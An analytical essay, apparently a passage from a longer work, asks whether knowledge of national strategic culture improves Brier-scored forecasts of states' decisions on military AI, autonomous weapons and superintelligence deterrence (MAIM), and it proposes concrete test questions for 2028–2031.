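Even if German, Japanese and Chinese cadets did respond differently to AI advice, a forecaster who already considers threat and capability would still need to know whether studying culture improves predictions enough to be worth the time. Threat and capability already predict a good deal of what states do with military AI.

### A test of added accuracy

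Suppose one team builds a baseline forecast from threat and capability, using each state's enemies, budget and AI industry. The baseline should also include other factors that clearly matter and are easy to observe, such as regime type and last year's policy, so that their effects aren't credited to culture. A second team writes a cultural reading of each state from older evidence and uses it to raise or lower the baseline probabilities. Both teams submit their forecasts before the events, and a third party scores them.

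The test must use cases that neither team used to build its forecast, so an account of German culture written after the long debate over armed drones can be tested only on later decisions. Kuznar, Heath and Popp treat national culture, organisational culture and material considerations as influences on behaviour, and think researchers must weigh them case by case. This test is one way to do that.

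The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − x)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event and scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they really believe.

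All the states, probabilities and outcomes in this example are invented.

| Question | Outcome | Baseline | With culture | Baseline score | Score with culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will State A let drones attack people without approval by 2030? | No | 60% | 30% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Will State B give most staff officers an AI assistant by 2028? | Yes | 90% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Will State C order a fighter that needs no pilot by 2030? | Yes | 70% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
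| Will State D accept a binding limit on autonomous weapons by 2030? | Yes | 30% | 50% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The cultural reading improved the forecasts for States A and D, worsened the one for State C and made no difference for State B. Overall, it improved the score by about 0.09. But a single different outcome would have reversed this result. If State A had let its drones attack without approval, the baseline would have averaged 0.19 and the cultural forecast 0.25. A real test would therefore need many more than four questions.

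Another problem is that the score can improve without any knowledge of culture. The cultural team moved the probability for States C and D to 50%, and that kind of caution improves the score whenever the baseline is overconfident. One check is to shuffle the readings, so that State A gets the adjustment meant for State C, and score everything again. If the wrong readings help as much as the right ones, the improvement did not come from culture.

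Forecasters who rely on culture also need to be careful about the length of time a forecast covers. If an event has the same independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. Suppose an analyst thinks an army's traditions leave only a 5% chance each year that it will drop its rule on human approval. The chance that it drops the rule within ten years is then about 40%. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast such risks add up, and a theory about slow change may make this mistake more likely.

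### What forecasting research has found

In his first large study of political forecasting, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, scored 284 experts on 28,000 forecasts. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), conservatives did no better than liberals and optimists no better than pessimists. Accuracy varied consistently only with how the experts thought.

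Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand ones. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes' probabilities more closely matched how often events happened, and that foxes were better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said the media nonetheless prefer pundits who don't say "on the other hand".

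An analyst who derives all Russian policy from the memory of invasion is a hedgehog, and so is a realist who derives it all from the balance of power. The finding so far gives no reason to prefer threat models to cultural ones. It does support using culture to adjust another forecast, as in the test above, rather than as the whole forecast.

The evidence on specialists is mixed. Collins says subject expertise raised confidence more than accuracy, and that simple rules extending the recent past into the future beat the experts. Tetlock and colleagues think reviewers have often exaggerated this result. The original study found that experts struggled to outperform people from other fields and to beat base rates (how often something usually happens) for changes of policy and leader, but it did not find that their forecasts were no better than chance.

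A smaller part of the project covered longer periods. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secession and changes to borders. The last outcomes were not known until 2022. Specialists on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference.

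*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that the specialists' advantage on proliferation also grew with time. When a country that went nuclear was compared with one that didn't, specialists' 25-year forecasts had given the first a higher probability 97% of the time, against 89% for generalists. So long-range forecasts about weapons are not hopeless, at least when change is rare and the likely candidates are known.

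This is only weak encouragement for cultural analysts. The proliferation specialists may have known about centrifuges and reactors as well as national attitudes, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Those who studied secession and civil war, where identity matters a great deal, gained nothing from their expertise. The groups were also small, with only 4 of 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of 34 in 1997 counting as proliferation specialists, and they had little time to think.

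Later tournaments were much larger. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence community paid five university groups to compete at forecasting events such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how one of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers worldwide. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters knew more about politics than the rest, were more open-minded and spent more time updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams also helped.

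These results compare kinds of forecaster, not forecasts of the same events made with and without a cultural reading. Published scores for strategic culture are hard to find. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) comes closest, although its examples are neorealists and neo-institutionalists. It argues that a theorist's forecasting record is weak evidence of whether the theory is true, but strong evidence of how far to trust the theorist's policy advice. By the same reasoning, if cultural analysts forecast well, that would be a reason to consult them about military AI, even if nobody could say exactly why they did well.

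### When culture should help

The record of earlier weapons suggests that a cultural adjustment will help most under three conditions.

Culture should improve a forecast when there is little evidence about what works. The Royal Navy's belief that carriers were there to support battleships became much harder to defend once a war had shown what carriers could do. For AI, the evidence varies by task. Every general staff has seen what cheap drones can do in the war between Russia and Ukraine, but none has wartime evidence on whether AI agents should help command an army corps.

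Culture is more likely to improve a forecast when the threat is not urgent. Germany took much longer to decide on armed drones before Russia invaded Ukraine than it took to decide on loitering munitions afterwards. Gray held that culture shows more under pressure, but he had hasty decisions in mind, and a ministry in the third year of a war has had time to learn from its losses. Culture may therefore predict how a state acts in the first hours of a crisis better than it predicts what the state buys during a long war.

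The state should also be able to afford several options. Officers' beliefs may affect whether a rich country automates its air defences, its logistics or its fighters, but a country that can buy only one kind of drone will buy that kind whatever its officers believe.

Analysts can check all three conditions before making a forecast, so they can decide in advance how much weight to give culture. They might move a probability by up to 30 points for a rich state at peace choosing among untried systems, and not at all for a state at war. Setting the weight in advance makes the theory easier to test. If the adjustments improved accuracy just as much where the conditions were absent, the explanation for when culture matters would be wrong.

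### What is different about advanced AI

On the first condition, advanced AI looks like a good subject for cultural forecasting, because there is little experience of using it in war and inherited beliefs can influence judgements more when the facts are unclear. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks the most dangerous period may be the one before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In that period, states are deeply uncertain about their rivals' capabilities and intentions. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

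But AI capabilities change in months, while beliefs about force change over decades. A stable belief helps a forecaster only if the forecaster knows what it applies to. An army may have firm views about who can order an attack and none about who can write the staff paper recommending one. If the same model does both within a year or two, officers could treat it as a weapon or as an assistant, and their traditions would support opposite rules. A forecast for 2030 therefore requires an estimate of what AI will be able to do by then. Miles Brundage, another contributor, forecast in 2025 that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. An analyst who disagreed with that date could make a different forecast from one who agreed, even if both understood the army's culture correctly, and at least one of them would be wrong.

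The lack of a precedent also removes the base rates that forecasters normally start from. Tetlock's proliferation specialists could look back on more than forty years of states acquiring or giving up nuclear programmes, but nobody has a comparable record of states putting AI agents in charge of a headquarters. Analysts can use earlier technologies as a substitute, but the forecast then depends on which one they pick. An analyst who starts from nuclear weapons would expect tight political control, while one who starts from radio, which captains were reluctant to use for fifteen years, would expect slow adoption.

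Private companies make it even harder to forecast from a country's strategic culture. They decide which models to build, when to release them and sometimes which military uses to refuse, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed. Most of these companies are young, so they have had little time to pass on beliefs about force. An analyst may learn more from a company's contracts and its founders' public statements than from its country's history.

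AI may also change the beliefs that make up a strategic culture. Kreps describes AGI as a "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding between states. If staff officers in several countries consult similar models every day, their assumptions about force might grow more alike, and cultural analysis based on older texts would gradually become less useful. But a government might instead train a model on its own doctrine and history, and its answers would then repeat the old beliefs to new officers.

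### Using AI to model an adversary's culture

In *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare*, James and Brahimi (2025) propose automating cultural analysis by training models on an adversary's history, ideology and memoirs as well as its forces. "Nurtured consciousness" is their term for reasoning shaped by culture, trauma and identity, and doesn't imply that the model is conscious. They suggest that a Chinese commander influenced by the 1979 war with Vietnam might be cautious in mountains. Training on Chinese military memoirs might let a model account for this caution, which it couldn't learn from force counts alone.

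James and Brahimi want such systems checked against observed behaviour, but they give no accuracy results, and James is a partner in a firm that invests in military AI. The systems could mislead forecasters. A cautious commander's memoir shows what he chose to write, and another officer may have learned from the same war to attack faster. A model trained to find cultural differences might also exaggerate them, an error Johnston warns human analysts against. The Soviet program VRYAN is a discouraging precedent because it fed leaders' fears of an American attack back to them as numbers.

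The proposal would be easy to test, though. Researchers could give the same model the same questions twice, once with only data on threats and capabilities and once with the cultural material added, and compare the Brier scores. Kuznar, Heath and Popp's diagram of identity, values, norms and perceptions could supply the structure, since they suggest turning it into a computer model. The questions would have to cover events after the model's training ended, because a model trained on reports of the Heron TP decision, for example, can't forecast it.

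### The threat to sabotage superintelligence

One influential forecast about advanced AI makes almost no use of culture. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. States would do this by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to building it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

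In a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out the reasoning:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that gave it total dominance, perhaps even over nuclear powers.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could disrupt the project, because it would need huge, hot data centres that are hard to hide, fragile supply chains and laboratories with weak security.
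4. Knowing this, a state would hesitate to make the attempt, especially by letting AI systems design their successors without human help.

This argument largely assumes that states reason alike. Hendrycks and Khoja write that we should assume Chinese analysts are "just as alert" as American ones to the strategic importance of AI. They attribute the differences they do expect between states to capability. Russia, for instance, might prefer preventive war because its AI programmes are weak. The state in this argument is close to the generic strategist that Snyder complained about in 1977.

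Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes the forecast easier to examine by splitting the case in which the United States leads into three claims, each with a probability. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, heads a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

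On the first claim, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This matters a great deal, because a government that doesn't expect superintelligence has no reason to sabotage a rival's attempt to build it. But this doubt is an opinion about a recent technology, so one good demonstration could change it, and analysts of strategic culture have no special insight into it.

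Culture bears more directly on the second claim. Delaney expects China to start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. An analyst who accepted Stevens's account of Chinese strategy might instead expect a single large surprise blow, followed by an offer to stop. Another might think that Chinese leaders would never attack the territory of a nuclear power over something that had not happened yet. If the first analyst raised the 60% to 80%, the overall figure would be about 34%. If the second lowered it to 40%, the figure would be about 17%. The two cultural readings change the forecast substantially but in opposite directions, and there is no record to show which analyst to trust. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question whether leaders would order aggressive sabotage.

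The third claim is about Americans, whose traditions don't settle the forecast either. Delaney thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning this race, but that officials might refuse to back down for fear of looking weak.

Hendrycks and Khoja have several good replies. Cultural differences should matter least when a state's survival is threatened, as it would be here. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so states would not have to overcome a tradition to start. Norms can also adapt. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and it has lasted even though its assumptions have not always held. Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to keep discussing what they would consider unacceptable, which would help rivals that do see the world differently understand one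 another.

The point about norms is the weakest, because governments can be slow to adapt. The Soviet Union took about a decade to move away from pre-emption. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have AI systems reaching superintelligence within months to years of starting to design their successors. A government that took even a third as long to adjust as the Soviet Union did could still be debating whether sabotage was acceptable when the race ended. So culture may matter here mainly by delaying adaptation, as Desch allowed.

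Leaders would also have to believe the first step in the argument. James Fearon, who also contributed to the 2025 collection, argues that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, since the rival could use decoys, isolate its computers and find other ways to deliver its weapons. A government that agreed with him would have much less reason for sabotage. Brundage warns of the opposite case, in which a state fears its deterrent is about to fail and feels it must strike first.

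Some alternatives to threatening sabotage depend less on knowing how a rival thinks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making a country's AI systems resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead or attack. Backup data centres help whether the opponent is cautious or reckless. A threat of sabotage works only if the opponent interprets it correctly, so supporters of such threats need more cultural knowledge than their argument suggests.

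### Four questions for the next four years

Debate alone probably won't settle how much culture improves a forecast. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and skilled generalist forecasters discuss threats to humanity, including AI, for four months. Neither group changed the other's views much. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools should instead agree on questions beforehand, state how far each answer would change their minds, and keep a public record of whether they change their minds as promised.

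The table lists four questions on which the two approaches should give different forecasts. The probabilities are rough starting points that each side would want to revise.

| Question | Threat and capability | With culture | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 31 December 2029, will Germany publicly authorise its forces to use a weapon that attacks people without a person approving each target? | 35% | 10% | Germans remain unusually wary of force, and official policy rests on human decisions |
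| Will the US Air Force's budget request for fiscal year 2031 include more uncrewed combat aircraft than crewed fighters? | 65% | 35% | Pilots still lead the service and decide what it asks for |
| By 31 December 2028, will the Chinese government publicly name a stage of AI development that it would act to stop another state from reaching? | 20% | 5% | Deterrence works better with a warning, but a preference for surprise favours silence |
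| By 31 December 2030, will Japan publicly support a legally binding treaty limiting autonomous weapons? | 10% | 35% | Japan's antimilitarist identity favours limits, but its neighbours and its ally give it reasons to avoid them |

The German question refers to each target because, under a looser wording, the government could call a weapon partially autonomous and both sides could claim to be right. If Germany keeps its present rule, the cultural forecast scores 0.01 and the baseline about 0.12. If Germany drops the rule, the scores are 0.81 and about 0.42. Lower scores are better, so the cultural forecaster can beat the baseline by about 0.11 but could lose to it by about 0.39.

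The Air Force question tests the culture of a military service rather than that of a nation. It counts aircraft because uncrewed ones may be so much cheaper that a service could buy hundreds and still spend most of its money on crewed fighters. A second question about spending would show whether the Air Force had changed its priorities or had only bought more uncrewed aircraft.

The question about China is the least informative of the four if the answer is no. Both forecasters consider that answer likely, and a secretive government might stay silent whatever its traditions. A public warning would be more informative, because its probability in the baseline forecast is four times that in the cultural forecast.

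The list includes Japan because the cultural forecast is the higher of the two there. It is the lower one in the other three cases, so if all three answers were no, a forecaster who only assumed that governments rarely do anything new would appear to have expert knowledge of culture.
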